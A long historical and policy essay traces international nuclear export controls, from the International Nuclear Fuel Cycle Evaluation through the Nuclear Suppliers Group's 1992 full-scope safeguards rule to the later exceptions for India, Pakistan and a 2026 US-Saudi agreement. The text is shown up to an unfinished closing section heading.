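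The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE) opened in Washington on 19 October 1977 with 40 countries. By the end, 66 had taken part, according to *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation* by Skjoldebrand, who coordinated the IAEA's technical contributions. Unlike the London Club, INFCE included developing countries that bought nuclear goods. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all took part, although none had joined the NPT. The work was divided among eight working groups, led by countries that had volunteered.

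| Working group | Co-chairs |
|---|---|
| 1. Supplies of uranium and heavy water | Canada, Egypt, India |
| 2. Enrichment capacity | France, Iran, West Germany |
| 3. Assurances of long-term supply | Australia, Philippines, Switzerland |
| 4. Reprocessing and recycling of plutonium | Britain, Japan |
| 5. Fast breeders | Belgium, Italy, Soviet Union |
| 6. Management of spent fuel | Argentina, Spain |
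| 7. Waste disposal | Finland, Netherlands, Sweden |
| 8. Other fuel cycles and reactor designs | Romania, South Korea, United States |

By Skjoldebrand's count, the groups held 134 meetings and produced about 25,000 pages of material. *INFCE and US non-proliferation policy* (1980) reports 519 experts from 46 countries but only 61 meetings, possibly because it left out smaller sessions. Abram Chayes, an American law professor who had belonged to the Ford–Mitre group, chaired the committee that coordinated the work.

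Countries risked little by joining INFCE. Under its terms of reference, participants agreed that it was a technical study and not a negotiation, that its results would bind nobody, and that it would not jeopardise their existing fuel-cycle policies. So there was no agreed pause. The countries that volunteered to lead the study's groups also had interests in their subjects. Britain and Japan, both committed to reprocessing, led the group that assessed it, while the United States led the group looking for alternatives.

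### No technical fix

INFCE finished in Vienna in February 1980 without finding a fuel cycle that would remove the danger of proliferation. Engineers could mix plutonium with uranium or leave it contaminated with radioactive waste, but a government with a modest chemical plant could undo most such measures. Farinelli, reviewing the technical results, found that no really new strategy had emerged and that useful measures would probably be institutional, such as international plutonium stores, fewer and preferably multinational sensitive plants, and better safeguards.

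The study also declined to rank fuel cycles by risk. The European Commission's *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980) explains that the risk depended on circumstances that varied between countries and over time. It adds that a decision to acquire weapons is political and that civil nuclear power is neither the easiest nor the cheapest way to make them.

These points are true, but they don't address the American argument that a country with only spent fuel must reprocess it before it can make a bomb, which gives others time to notice. A parallel American assessment, quoted in a staff summary for the NRC, concluded that recycling was vulnerable to a wide range of threats, while current once-through fuel cycles were vulnerable only to the most sophisticated ones. INFCE could not easily state that conclusion because its members included governments that were already recycling.

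American officials assessed their gains and losses before the final conference. *INFCE Status Report* (1979) counts as gains the findings that recycling in ordinary reactors offered only marginal savings and that waste disposal did not require reprocessing, along with agreement to use less highly enriched uranium in research reactors. The losses included a strong economic case for breeders and "grossly exaggerated" forecasts of nuclear growth. Breeders looked attractive largely because the forecasts made uranium look scarce.

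The Commission thought the results had largely vindicated the Community's wish to keep open the option of using plutonium. It agreed that recycling in ordinary reactors was unlikely to save much and that breeder reactors would do better only if their costs fell, but it gave more weight to security of supply. The White House worried that Gerard Smith, Carter's ambassador for non-proliferation, had departed from his approved speech by accepting INFCE's refusal to generalise about risks. *Carter. NLC-7-31-7-19-3* (2021), a summary of the memorandum that raised this concern, also mentions a fear that international plutonium storage might make the spread of plutonium respectable.

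Governments acted on only part of the advice. Talks on an international plutonium store ended in 1982 without agreement, and a committee on assured fuel supplies gave up in 1987. The work on research reactors was a clear success. Engineers developed denser fuels that worked with uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, and dozens of reactors switched to them over the following decades.

### Was it good diplomacy?

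Nye defended the policy in *Maintaining a Nonproliferation Regime* (1981). He thought the Indian test and the oil crisis had broken the old consensus on nuclear trade, and he valued INFCE mainly as a way to gain time and rebuild agreement. On this view, having suppliers and buyers again discuss plutonium as a common problem mattered more than whether the final report endorsed American preferences.

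Smith and George Rathjens, who had worked with him on the subject, were much more critical in *Reassessing Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy*, published the same year. They argued that Washington had antagonised close allies over technology the allies considered essential and had made itself look like an unreliable supplier. They wanted Washington to concentrate on the countries likely to seek weapons and on their reasons for doing so. Rathjens had been a member of the Ford–Mitre group with Nye, so he and Nye had started from the same economic analysis.

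Smith had made a similar case inside the government. According to the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018), he wanted to let Japan reprocess American fuel without asking permission each time. Richard Holbrooke, the State Department's senior official for Asia, agreed that refusal could seriously damage relations. Robert Gallucci, a State Department planner, objected that Smith was treating breeders as inevitable, although each breeder fuel loading would contain enough plutonium for hundreds of weapons. Gerald Oplinger of the White House staff predicted that the planned reprocessing plants would leave a surplus of several hundred tons by 2000. A Japanese research institute had concluded that Japan did not need its second plant, a finding that White House staff called "something of a bombshell". Smith held talks with Japan and the Europeans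 in the summer of 1980, but Carter's defeat ended them.

Smith and Rathjens were right that Carter had not changed the minds of governments already committed to plutonium. West Germany's promise to sell no more reprocessing plants owed at least as much to France as to Carter. Most of the damage Smith and Rathjens complained of came from the unilateral demands of 1977 and the 1978 Act, and little of it from INFCE. INFCE gave Japan and the Europeans a forum where they could disagree with Washington without a public quarrel, and it postponed some decisions until the forecasts behind them had begun to look doubtful.

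The delay also hurt the suppliers, because INFCE put off the question of full-scope safeguards too, as Nye later told Stewart. Pakistan was buying centrifuge parts while diplomats argued about breeder reactors that might appear in the next century.

### What happened to the plutonium economy

The American complaint about growth forecasts proved correct. In 2000 the whole world, including the former communist countries, had about 350 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, less than half of INFCE's low estimate for the non-communist part alone. The price of uranium oxide, instead of rising, fell from $43 a pound in the late 1970s to around $10 for much of the 1990s. It later recovered, but in 2025 it was still well below the old peak after inflation. Breeders, which needed expensive uranium to justify their cost, also turned out to be expensive and often unreliable.

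Oplinger's forecast of a surplus was more accurate. By 2000 the world had roughly 200 tons of separated civil plutonium, because reprocessing plants kept running even though the breeder reactors meant to use it had not appeared.

France went furthest with what Carter had rejected, reprocessing spent fuel and reusing the plutonium. It closed its large Superphénix breeder in the late 1990s and dropped plans for a successor in 2019, but it still reprocesses about 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year at La Hague and recycles the plutonium in ordinary reactors. In 2024 the government decided to continue reprocessing beyond 2040 and to prepare new plants. Britain, which like France had sold reprocessing services to foreign customers, stopped reprocessing in 2022 with about 140 tons of plutonium in store.

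Japan's experience supports the case Carter's economists made against plutonium. Its Monju breeder reactor ran for only 250 days in more than twenty years, and the government decided in 2016 to dismantle it. The Tokai reprocessing plant has closed. A second reprocessing plant, at Rokkasho, was supposed to open in 1997, but in August 2024 its owner postponed completion for the twenty-seventh time, to the financial year ending in March 2027. In July 2018 Japan promised to reduce its plutonium stock, then about 47 tons. At the end of 2024 it still had about 44 tons, most of it in Britain and France. The United States does not allow South Korea to reprocess American-supplied fuel in the way Japan can, and South Korea has long asked why Japan is treated differently.

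India and China are still pursuing breeder reactors. India has little uranium but much thorium, and wants breeders as a step towards using the thorium. It began loading the core of a 500-megawatt breeder at Kalpakkam in March 2024, about twenty years after construction started. China started a 600-megawatt fast reactor at Xiapu in 2023 and has been building a second, along with reprocessing plants. The last figures it published for its civil plutonium were for 2016, and American officials suspect that the reactors could also supply its weapons programme.

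In the United States, President Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981. Reprocessing has not been prohibited there since, although Clements (2024), in *Tribute to Jimmy Carter*, writes that a prohibition has remained in place. No company came forward to finish Barnwell, because the business looked unprofitable and companies feared that another president would change the policy again. President Biden's energy department paid for new research on reprocessing, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to recommend ways to recycle spent fuel and to offer surplus weapons plutonium to companies as reactor fuel.

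## How did full-scope safeguards become common policy in 1992?

The suppliers did not take up the question of full-scope safeguards again when Carter's fuel-cycle study ended in 1980, and they held no full meeting until March 1991. In the meantime, twelve more governments adopted the London Guidelines. Canada, the United States and four other suppliers already had national policies of selling only to buyers with full-scope safeguards. According to Strulak, Japan was the next to adopt such a policy, in 1989, followed by Germany in 1990.

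Strulak blames the long gap on commercial interest. Some suppliers did not want to go beyond the 1977 conditions, and in the mid-1980s they resisted attempts even to discuss full-scope safeguards. He does not blame the Cold War, since Eastern and Western governments both tried to revive the group. By 1990 new reactor orders had become rare, so a strict supplier probably gave up less business than it would have in 1975.

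In 1990 a committee of the NPT review conference recommended that suppliers require full-scope safeguards. It also asked them to coordinate controls on goods the treaty did not cover, such as tritium, a form of hydrogen used in some nuclear weapons. The group's official history, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, credits these recommendations with helping to revive the group. The recommendations had limited authority because the conference as a whole failed to agree on a final document. But they weakened an argument France had made in 1978, that another meeting would lead developing countries to accuse the suppliers of ganging up on them. That was harder to argue once a committee open to all treaty members had asked for stricter rules.

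In London, France had objected that full-scope safeguards would impose the NPT's obligations on countries that had not joined. By March 1991 it was ready to accept them and was reconsidering its own refusal to join, according to Stewart. He thinks that de Gaulle's policy of staying outside the treaty made less sense after the Cold War and would have undermined the disarmament initiatives France wanted to launch. France announced in June 1991 that it would join and did so on 3 August 1992. The suppliers had adopted the common rule four months earlier, so France's decision to join mattered more than its formal membership.

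Other European suppliers moved toward requiring full-scope safeguards at the same time. Britain announced a full-scope policy on 24 September 1991, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 18 October 1991 vol 196 cc294-5W* (1991). By 11 October, France, Belgium and the Netherlands had one too, and Italy intended to follow, according to the summary of a British file, *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023).

### What Iraq changed

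Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted full-scope safeguards, so the policy these governments were adopting would not have stopped it from buying a reactor. It had secretly bought dual-use goods and used them to make equipment on the trigger list. Its programme was therefore a reason to control dual-use items, as Pakistan's purchases had been in the 1970s.

The dates only loosely support Stewart's claim that the discovery of Iraq's programme was the main reason the suppliers met again. Carlton Thorne, the American official who later led the work on dual-use controls, said at a seminar held by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1997) that the United States had begun serious talks on these controls with other suppliers in mid-1990. An American delegation seeking support in Western Europe had reached Stockholm when the Gulf War began in January 1991. Inspectors did not start work in Iraq until May,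 two months after the suppliers had met. The war made governments more willing to agree, and the inspectors' findings then sped up the negotiations.

Britain had another reason to want common controls. The European Community was about to remove its internal trade barriers, and dual-use goods would move freely between countries with strict export rules and countries with loose ones.

### The meeting in The Hague

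The Dutch government invited every state that had adopted the guidelines to The Hague from 5 to 7 March 1991. All 26 came, nearly half for the first time. The Dutch called it an informal meeting of "adherents" and avoided any suggestion of a club. Stewart adds that the informality was partly meant to placate Moscow, whose representative at the IAEA had argued for including big customers such as India. British diplomats who asked in Moscow found that the Soviet government largely shared Britain's view.

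Most participants wanted multilateral controls on dual-use items, though some preferred national ones, according to *Pages 207-209 from FCO 177-96* (2023). The participants set up a working group under Thorne to draft an arrangement. Finland led the work on aligning the trigger list with the Zangger Committee's longer one. The Dutch approached five countries that had begun to export nuclear goods: Argentina, Brazil, China, South Korea and Yugoslavia. Brazil was willing to discuss non-proliferation measures, according to *Pages 74-76 from FCO 177-96* (2023).

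### The condition adopted in Warsaw

Twenty-seven states, now including Austria, met in Warsaw from 31 March to 3 April 1992. Most already had a full-scope policy, but the policies differed. They usually required full-scope safeguards for any "significant" new supply without defining the word. Germany pressed for more precise definitions. It had earlier proposed writing the condition into the guidelines, but before Warsaw it came to prefer a separate statement because it feared that stricter guidelines would deter new suppliers (*Pages 10-11 from FCO 177-779* (2023) summarises its comments). The delegates adopted a statement, which also meant they did not have to ask their governments to approve an amendment. They amended the guidelines a year later in Lucerne.

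Under the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), suppliers should not authorise the transfer of any trigger-list item to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless that state has a safeguards agreement in force covering all nuclear material in its current and future peaceful activities. The press release issued by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) referred to "significant, new nuclear exports", but the policy has no such limit and applies to a single reactor part as well as a whole reactor. In 1975 the seven founders could not agree on full-scope safeguards even for the sale of an enrichment plant.

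The statement allows two exceptions. A supplier may send goods to a country without full-scope safeguards if the goods are essential for the safe operation of an existing plant and that plant is under safeguards. The supplier should inform the other suppliers and, if appropriate, consult them. The condition does not apply to agreements and contracts that existed on 3 April 1992, although British officials recorded an expectation that governments would bring these into line as soon as possible.

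The statement does not define "essential" or name anyone to judge what qualifies. It also leaves unclear whether an old cooperation agreement could cover a reactor ordered years later. Members later quarrelled over both exceptions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) keep the safety exception in almost the same words.

From April 1992 a country outside the NPT had to open all its nuclear plants to inspectors before it could order a power reactor, so staying outside the treaty no longer made buying one easier. But if that country then asked for a reprocessing plant, the guidelines still required only "restraint" from the seller. Stewart notes that the members could not agree on anything firmer for enrichment and reprocessing.

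### Controls on dual-use goods

Thorne's working group met for a week at a time in The Hague, Brussels, Annapolis and Interlaken, and finished in January 1992. In Warsaw, the members only had to adopt its guidelines and list of about 65 items. Lundy (1998), an engineer at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said in the talk *Nuclear Export Controls and the CTBT* that about half of the items are listed because they help turn weapons material into a working bomb. The earlier lists had dealt only with producing the material.

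The list describes each item narrowly so that ordinary trade can continue. For example, it covers high-frequency inverters but not other inverters. A buyer does not need full-scope safeguards to obtain a listed item, but the seller's government has to consider each order. It should refuse if the buyer would use the goods for nuclear explosives or in a fuel cycle without safeguards, if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to such uses, or if the sale would work against non-proliferation in general. It should also obtain a statement of intended use from the buyer.

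These tests require judgement, so two careful governments could reach different conclusions about the same customer. Britain therefore doubted that a list and guidelines would be enough. In a statement to the working group, summarised in *Pages 54-57 from FCO 177-96* (2023), it proposed adding consultations, exchanges of information and notices of denied licences. The members put these into a memorandum of understanding, and the new controls took effect on 1 January 1993.

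### What happens after a refusal

Suppose that a buyer orders a furnace suitable for melting uranium from a company in country A.

1. The company applies for an export licence, and A's government refuses because it suspects a weapons programme.
2. A sends a denial notice to the Japanese mission in Vienna, which acts as the group's point of contact and passes the notice to the other members.
3. The buyer orders the same furnace from a company in country B, whose officials find the notice when they check the application.
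4. B may not approve the sale without first consulting A, which can explain its suspicions.
5. B makes its own decision.

A member has no veto in this procedure, whereas any CoCom member could block another's request for an exception to the embargo. The NSG itself never approves or refuses a licence, which kept it acceptable to governments that insisted on controlling their own exports.

The notices are confidential because, as Thorne explained, publishing them would lead the buyer to disguise its next order better. Officials soon found that the notices circulated too slowly. A buyer refused by one country could get its furnace from another before the second government heard of the refusal, so the members introduced a computerised system for sharing them.

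Consultation before a sale also changes rival suppliers' incentives. In the two-supplier example, a supplier that sells alone gains 1 and its rival loses 3. If the first supplier has to announce its intention, the rival can cut its own loss to 1 by selling too. The first supplier then also loses 1, so it does better to refuse, however little it cares about future rounds.

The result assumes that governments consult one another. A government that intends to undercut its rivals can ignore a notice of refusal and keep its sale secret, and the procedure cannot expose it. Consultation also does little to restrain a supplier that would gain from the sale even if others sold too. A notice may even help such a supplier by identifying a customer still looking for a seller. The system works best when the suppliers are honest and the buyer conceals an earlier refusal.

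Denial notices cover only dual-use items. For trigger-list goods, members of the Zangger Committee had long exchanged confidential annual reports on sales to countries outside the NPT, but a competing supplier might not see a report until months after the sale. In Warsaw the suppliers supported a voluntary system for reporting transfers of such goods to the IAEA, whose board approved it in February 1993.

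The members agreed in Lucerne in 1993 to hold a plenary meeting every year and to decide by consensus. They also held regular consultations on dual-use exports and set up a working group on information sharing. Strulak points out that such exchanges matter most to countries with small intelligence services, which would otherwise know little about a buyer beyond what it told them.

There were 28 members by then, because the Czech Republic and Slovakia had replaced Czechoslovakia. Until 1993 a country could take part by telling the IAEA in writing that it accepted the guidelines. Under the Lucerne rules it also had to accept the dual-use controls, and every existing member had to agree to invite it. Membership reached 34 in 1997 and is now 48.

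### Did the group work before 1992?

Stewart argues that the NSG became a functional regime only in the early 1990s, although he writes that most earlier accounts date this to the 1970s. In his view, the London Club produced little more than another trigger list and a limited agreement on conditions of sale, and stopped meeting before it had finished its main tasks.

Lundy offers some evidence that the guidelines worked earlier. He says the suppliers had "effectively" denied Pakistan specially designed nuclear equipment by adopting the guidelines, so most of its attempted purchases were of dual-use goods. If so, the original controls worked well enough to make Pakistan change its methods. But the guidelines were only partly responsible, because they would have allowed France to deliver the reprocessing plant that President Giscard cancelled.

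Thorne also rejects the idea that the guidelines lay dormant. The number of governments applying them nearly doubled, and the Zangger Committee did useful technical work in the 1980s. Britain led a revision of the committee's list entry on centrifuges, the United States one on reprocessing, and the Soviet Union one on gaseous diffusion, an older method of enrichment. Thorne thinks this cooperation made the agreements of the 1990s easier to reach. But in the same work, the committee found many dual-use items that it could not list. It could only urge governments to do their best to control them, which he concedes was ineffective.

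On balance, the London Guidelines gave suppliers common conditions of sale from 1978, but the group could not extend those conditions and had no systematic way to find out which sales its members had refused. Stewart is right about 1992 in this respect.

Thorne is less convincing when he doubts that members would have agreed on any major improvement had the group met in the 1980s. The failed attempts of those years support him on full-scope safeguards. But dual-use controls might have been possible sooner, since they did not require France to change its mind about the NPT, and Thorne's group needed only about a year to draft them. However, the United States had been urging such controls on other suppliers since 1978, and many of those suppliers took most of the 1980s to see the need.

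The 1992 rules also had gaps. A country like Iraq, with full-scope safeguards and a secret weapons programme, still met the main condition for buying trigger-list goods. In 1994 the members added a principle that suppliers should approve a sale only if satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, whatever safeguards the buyer had accepted. In 1995 they extended the controls on know-how to everything on the trigger list, including ordinary power reactors. They did not agree until 2004 that governments should be able to stop the export of an unlisted item if they suspected that the buyer wanted it for a bomb.

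## Have the rules held when a member wanted an exception?

Within a decade, Russia had used both exceptions to the 1992 rule, one for safety and one for older agreements, to supply India, which still refused full-scope safeguards.

### Russian reactors and fuel for India

In 1988 the Soviet Union agreed to build two large power reactors at Kudankulam, in southern India. The Soviet collapse stalled the project for years. Russia and India revived it in June 1998, about six weeks after India had tested nuclear weapons. Russia argued that the 1988 agreement still applied, but the new terms let India keep the spent fuel instead of sending it back. The United States objected. Members met in Vienna that October because of the Indian and Pakistani tests and, according to the group's own history in the NPT Briefing Book, reaffirmed their commitment to the guidelines. They had no procedure for ruling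 on whether an old agreement covered a new contract, and Russian engineers began building in 2002.

Russia had a weaker case for fuelling the American-built reactors at Tarapur. France had stopped supplying fuel in the early 1990s, and China, then outside the group, had taken over for a time. In 2000 Russia agreed to sell the fuel, citing the safety exception. But a reactor that runs out of fuel does not become dangerous, because its operators can shut it down. India needed the fuel for electricity. That December nearly all the other members called the sale inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Russia delivered the fuel anyway and faced no penalty.

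The objections had some effect. In 2004 Russia told India that the NSG's rules prevented further deliveries, and it put off building more reactors at Kudankulam for the same reason. In 2006 it cited safety again and sold India about 60 more tons. By then President George W. Bush wanted to open nuclear trade with India and had promised to encourage other suppliers to consider supplying fuel for Tarapur. American officials complained mainly that Russia had not waited for the group to change its rule.

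### The waiver of 2008

Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced their plan for civil nuclear cooperation in July 2005. In 2006, Congress allowed the President to exempt India from the full-scope condition in the 1978 law. The NSG then had to lift its own condition by consensus.

In return, India offered to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and put the civilian plants under IAEA safeguards, including 14 of the 22 power reactors it had running or under construction. It also offered to sign an Additional Protocol, which normally gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access. It would follow the NSG's guidelines in its own exports, help limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty ending the production of material for weapons.

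Supporters of the waiver argued that India would never join the NPT and that thirty years of denial had not stopped its weapons programme. They said the waiver would give inspectors access to more reactors and formally commit India, which had a good record of controlling its own exports, to the suppliers' rules. The Bush administration also wanted India as a partner in balancing China.

Opponents answered that India would get the main benefit of joining the NPT without giving up its weapons. Indian reactors were running at roughly half capacity because the country could not mine enough uranium for them. Opponents also argued that imported fuel for the civilian reactors would free domestic uranium for the eight reactors that inspectors would not enter, or for making weapons plutonium. This is a familiar weakness of item-specific safeguards.

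The members first discussed an American draft in Vienna in August 2008. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the opposition to it, and governments proposed more than fifty amendments.

| What the holdouts wanted | What the members adopted |
|---|---|
| Supply ends if India tests again | Members meet and consult if any of them thinks it necessary |
| No enrichment or reprocessing technology for India | No specific ban, but the ordinary guidelines apply, including restraint |
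| Periodic review of the exception | Regular consultation, and reports on approved transfers |

The first demand was moderate, since American law already ended American exports after a new Indian test unless the President intervened. The United States was asking the other members to accept a looser condition than its own. On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated the promise not to test, which the holdouts could cite as a reason for agreeing. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to give way, after American calls to their governments, and the members adopted the waiver the next day. *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a commentary in the Pakistani newspaper The News, calls the American lobbying arm-twisting.

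Inspectors gained access to the reactors India had promised to open. But India's Additional Protocol, in force since 2014, is much narrower than the standard one and gives them no right to look for undeclared activities. Pakistan cited the waiver as a reason for blocking talks on the treaty that India had promised to support. Most of the trade went to countries other than the United States. Russia signed for more reactors at Kudankulam in December 2008, and Kazakhstan and Canada sold uranium. Fifteen years later, American companies had not started any reactors in India, partly because a 2010 Indian law exposed equipment suppliers to claims after an accident.

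### China's reactors for Pakistan

China agreed in 1991 to build a reactor of about 300 megawatts at Chashma, where France had abandoned its reprocessing plant. China joined the NSG in 2004, shortly after signing a contract for a second reactor. The full-scope condition applies to a new member only for agreements it makes after joining, so neither reactor broke the rules.

Around 2010 China confirmed that it would build two more reactors in Pakistan. It said that an earlier cooperation agreement with Pakistan covered them, but did not publish the agreement. American officials replied that China had mentioned only the second reactor when it joined the group, and that anything further needed an exception like India's. China did not ask for one. In *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (May 2010), China's foreign ministry praised the group's role in preventing proliferation and described China's own export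 controls as stringent.

The two reactors started up in 2016 and 2017. China then built two much larger ones near Karachi, and work on a large fifth reactor at Chashma began at the end of 2024. In *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, groups Russian and Chinese sales together as old contracts that the sellers continued to honour. That is a fair description of the first two reactors at Chashma, but it is hard to apply to a reactor begun twenty years after China joined the group, because a general agreement with no limit on the number of reactors could cover any future sale.

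The other members protested at first but had few means of going further. China could veto any finding against it, and the United States had just obtained an exception for India, Pakistan's rival. The reactors also posed little direct danger, because all of them are under IAEA safeguards and Pakistan makes its weapons plutonium in separate reactors that nobody inspects. The sales mainly damaged the full-scope rule, since Pakistan could now buy power reactors without accepting safeguards on all its nuclear facilities.

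### What counts as restraint?

Since 1978, the guidelines had called only for "restraint" in enrichment and reprocessing exports. In 2004, after investigators had exposed A. Q. Khan's sales of centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, President Bush proposed that suppliers refuse to sell such plants to any country that did not already have a working full-scale one. Canada, Brazil, Argentina and South Africa did not want to lose the option permanently. The big industrial countries agreed on temporary moratoria while the NSG looked for criteria that a buyer could meet.

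A draft of late 2008 nearly succeeded. Some members objected to judging buyers by vague tests such as the effect on regional stability, and Brazil would not accept a requirement to have an Additional Protocol. The members settled both points at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, in June 2011. A buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology must now:

- belong to the NPT and comply with it fully;
- not be the subject of an IAEA report of a serious safeguards breach that the agency's board is considering;
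- follow the NSG guidelines in its own exports;
- give the supplier binding promises on peaceful use, lasting safeguards and resale;
- meet agreed standards of security and safety;
- have full-scope safeguards and an Additional Protocol or, until it has a protocol, a regional inspection arrangement approved by the IAEA.

The last alternative accommodated Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's plants. Suppliers may still weigh other factors at their discretion. If they sell an enrichment plant, they should try to deliver it in a form the buyer cannot copy. The waiver had left open whether India could take part in this trade. Three years later the first criterion shut India out, and the Indian government protested.

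### The American agreement with Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia belongs to the NPT and has full-scope safeguards, so American companies can sell it power reactors without an exception to the group's rules. The controversy over the agreement the American and Saudi governments signed in July 2026 is about enrichment and inspections.

The U.S.-Saudi agreement would last 30 years. According to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, enrichment in Saudi Arabia would depend on a two-year joint study of whether it made commercial sense. The Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker* (2026) adds that the agreement could allow enrichment up to 20 per cent, the old London limit. The agreement does not require an Additional Protocol. A bilateral safeguards agreement would instead strengthen inspections, but only at sites where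 the two countries cooperate.

If Saudi engineers tested centrifuges in a workshop that held no uranium, an Additional Protocol would require the government to report the work and admit inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) points out that inspectors would have no right to enter under the bilateral agreement. They also could not search undeclared sites or take environmental samples over a wide area. The Association notes that President Trump urged every country to adopt the protocol in 2020.

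The White House says its nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia is for civilian purposes only and will benefit American industry, workers and supply chains, according to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). Saudi Arabia would spend tens of billions of dollars building Westinghouse AP1000 reactors. AGSI also sees a strategic benefit in thirty years of American influence over the Saudi programme. West Germany made much the same argument for its sale to Brazil in 1975.

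Competition among reactor suppliers supports part of this case. The Arms Control Association thinks Russia's Rosatom and South Korea's KEPCO could probably build reactors more cheaply and quickly. It also cites reports that a side letter lets Saudi Arabia choose foreign companies that offer better terms. The Association therefore doubts that the promised American orders will come, but the same competition means Saudi Arabia could buy reactors elsewhere if Washington refused. The argument is much weaker for enrichment, because Russia and South Korea have also accepted the 2011 criteria.

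Critics also fear the effect on other countries. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that Saudi Arabia would seek nuclear weapons if Iran did. Iran is unlikely to give up enrichment while the United States helps Saudi Arabia move towards it. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with Washington, but it may ask to renegotiate if another country in the region gets better terms. The Arms Control Association warns that other suppliers could make similar exceptions for America's adversaries.

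Signing the agreement does not by itself break the NSG's rules, which apply to transfers. The United States could still comply if the study ended without a plant, or if Saudi Arabia adopted the protocol before receiving any technology. An American-run plant might also satisfy the guideline against copying. But delivering enrichment technology under the present inspection terms would be very hard to reconcile with the 2011 criteria, since an agreement between seller and buyer is not a regional arrangement. Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) takes a third position, which is to approve the agreement and work to reduce its dangers.

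Congress had 90 days to review the agreement. House Democrats introduced a resolution against it in September (Zengerle, 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, Reuters), and Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced one in the Senate on 15 October. On 1 December the two senators expected a vote within days. Republicans control both chambers until January, so the resolution was unlikely to pass, and Trump could veto it if it did. AGSI expected the agreement to take effect in December. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and Merkley and Markey have promised to keep trying to stop the pact or add restrictions, but it will probably be in force before their party takes control.

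### Consensus among rivals

India has wanted to join the NSG as a full member since at least 2016, and in January 2026 the Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) described the bid as still open. Membership would give India a say in the rules and recognition as a responsible nuclear power. The United States and Russia support the bid. China led the opposition at the 2016 and 2017 plenaries, and in 2019 it said India must first sign the NPT. The News also names Switzerland and Austria among the governments that resisted. Pakistan applied a week after India, and India could veto Pakistan's application if India joined first.

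NPT membership is only one of the factors members are supposed to consider, so India can argue that the rules allow it to join. Its supporters can also point out that France helped found the group while outside the treaty. But the treaty recognised France as a nuclear-weapon state, and it will not recognise India as one. The Loop's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access* recommends deciding such cases on transparent technical criteria. That would make the process fairer, but members would still have to decide whether a nuclear-armed country outside the NPT can qualify.

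The group's routine work continues. The members met in Cape Town in 2025, the group's fiftieth anniversary year. Argentina, which took the chair after that plenary, reported to the NPT review conference in May 2026. Its report, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), mentions changes to the control lists after each plenary from 2023 to 2025. In 2024 the members also finished a five-year review of enrichment technology and decided by consensus that the special arrangements for enrichment needed no change. The United States joined that consensus two years before it signed with Saudi Arabia.

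Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gave a bleaker account in June 2026. Russia has been using its veto to keep new items off the lists of the NSG and two similar groups for other weapons technologies. The United States has lost interest in such cooperation and uses its export controls as leverage in trade talks. China praises the groups but has imposed controls on critical minerals that go far beyond what the groups have agreed. The two accounts are compatible if members now pass mainly uncontroversial changes. For example, the group's slides for the 2026 conference describe a change to the dual-use list that adjusted the temperature range for a type of gas-cooling turbine and added helium to the entry.

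Consensus therefore protects the existing rules from repeal but does not make members obey them. The United States needed every member's consent in 2008 because it wanted a formal change. Russia and China relied on their own interpretations of the existing exceptions, which required no one's consent and which no majority could overrule.

### Commerce or alliance?

Every supplier that sought these exceptions was a great power, although the theory of the suppliers' cartel described earlier relies on great powers to enforce restraint. Each also had a strategic reason. Russia was India's main arms supplier, China has long backed Pakistan against India, and the United States wanted India's help in balancing China. Trump insists that Saudi Arabia normalise relations with Israel as part of the nuclear bargain, though the agreement does not mention normalisation.

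Commercial interest also mattered, though not equally in all four cases. Russia's nuclear industry badly needed foreign orders in the 1990s. China lent Pakistan most of the money for its later reactors, so China was hardly seeking quick profits, though it did gain a first foreign site for its newest design. In the Indian case, the United States did the most to win the waiver but sold no reactors, which suggests that strategy mattered more to Washington than sales. The prospect of sales probably made it easier for France and Russia to agree.

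Israel's experience suggests that an alliance with the United States alone is not enough to win an exception. In 2007 Israel circulated criteria that would have let suppliers trade with some countries outside the NPT, including Israel. The NSG did not adopt the idea. Israel was a close American ally, but it offered a far smaller market than India.

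## Did supplier restraint slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and at what cost?

Members of the group have stretched its rules when they had a strong enough reason. If restraint nonetheless worked, exporters should have sold fewer enrichment and reprocessing plants after 1975. Governments that wanted a bomb should have needed more time and money to get one, and more of them should have given up.

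Falling sales of reprocessing plants, slower weapons programmes and decisions to abandon them could also have had causes other than supplier restraint. Orders for power reactors collapsed from the mid-1970s, and a country with few reactors has little use for a reprocessing plant, so sales might have fallen without any guidelines. Later weapons programmes mostly began in poorer countries than the early ones, which would have slowed them anyway. A country may give up its programme because it gains a powerful ally, fears losing one, or changes government.

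These causes cannot be separated by timing because they overlapped. While the London Club was meeting, West Germany, Italy and Japan joined the NPT, and Congress passed two laws that threatened to cut off American aid to countries importing enrichment or reprocessing equipment.

### Who sold sensitive plants, and when

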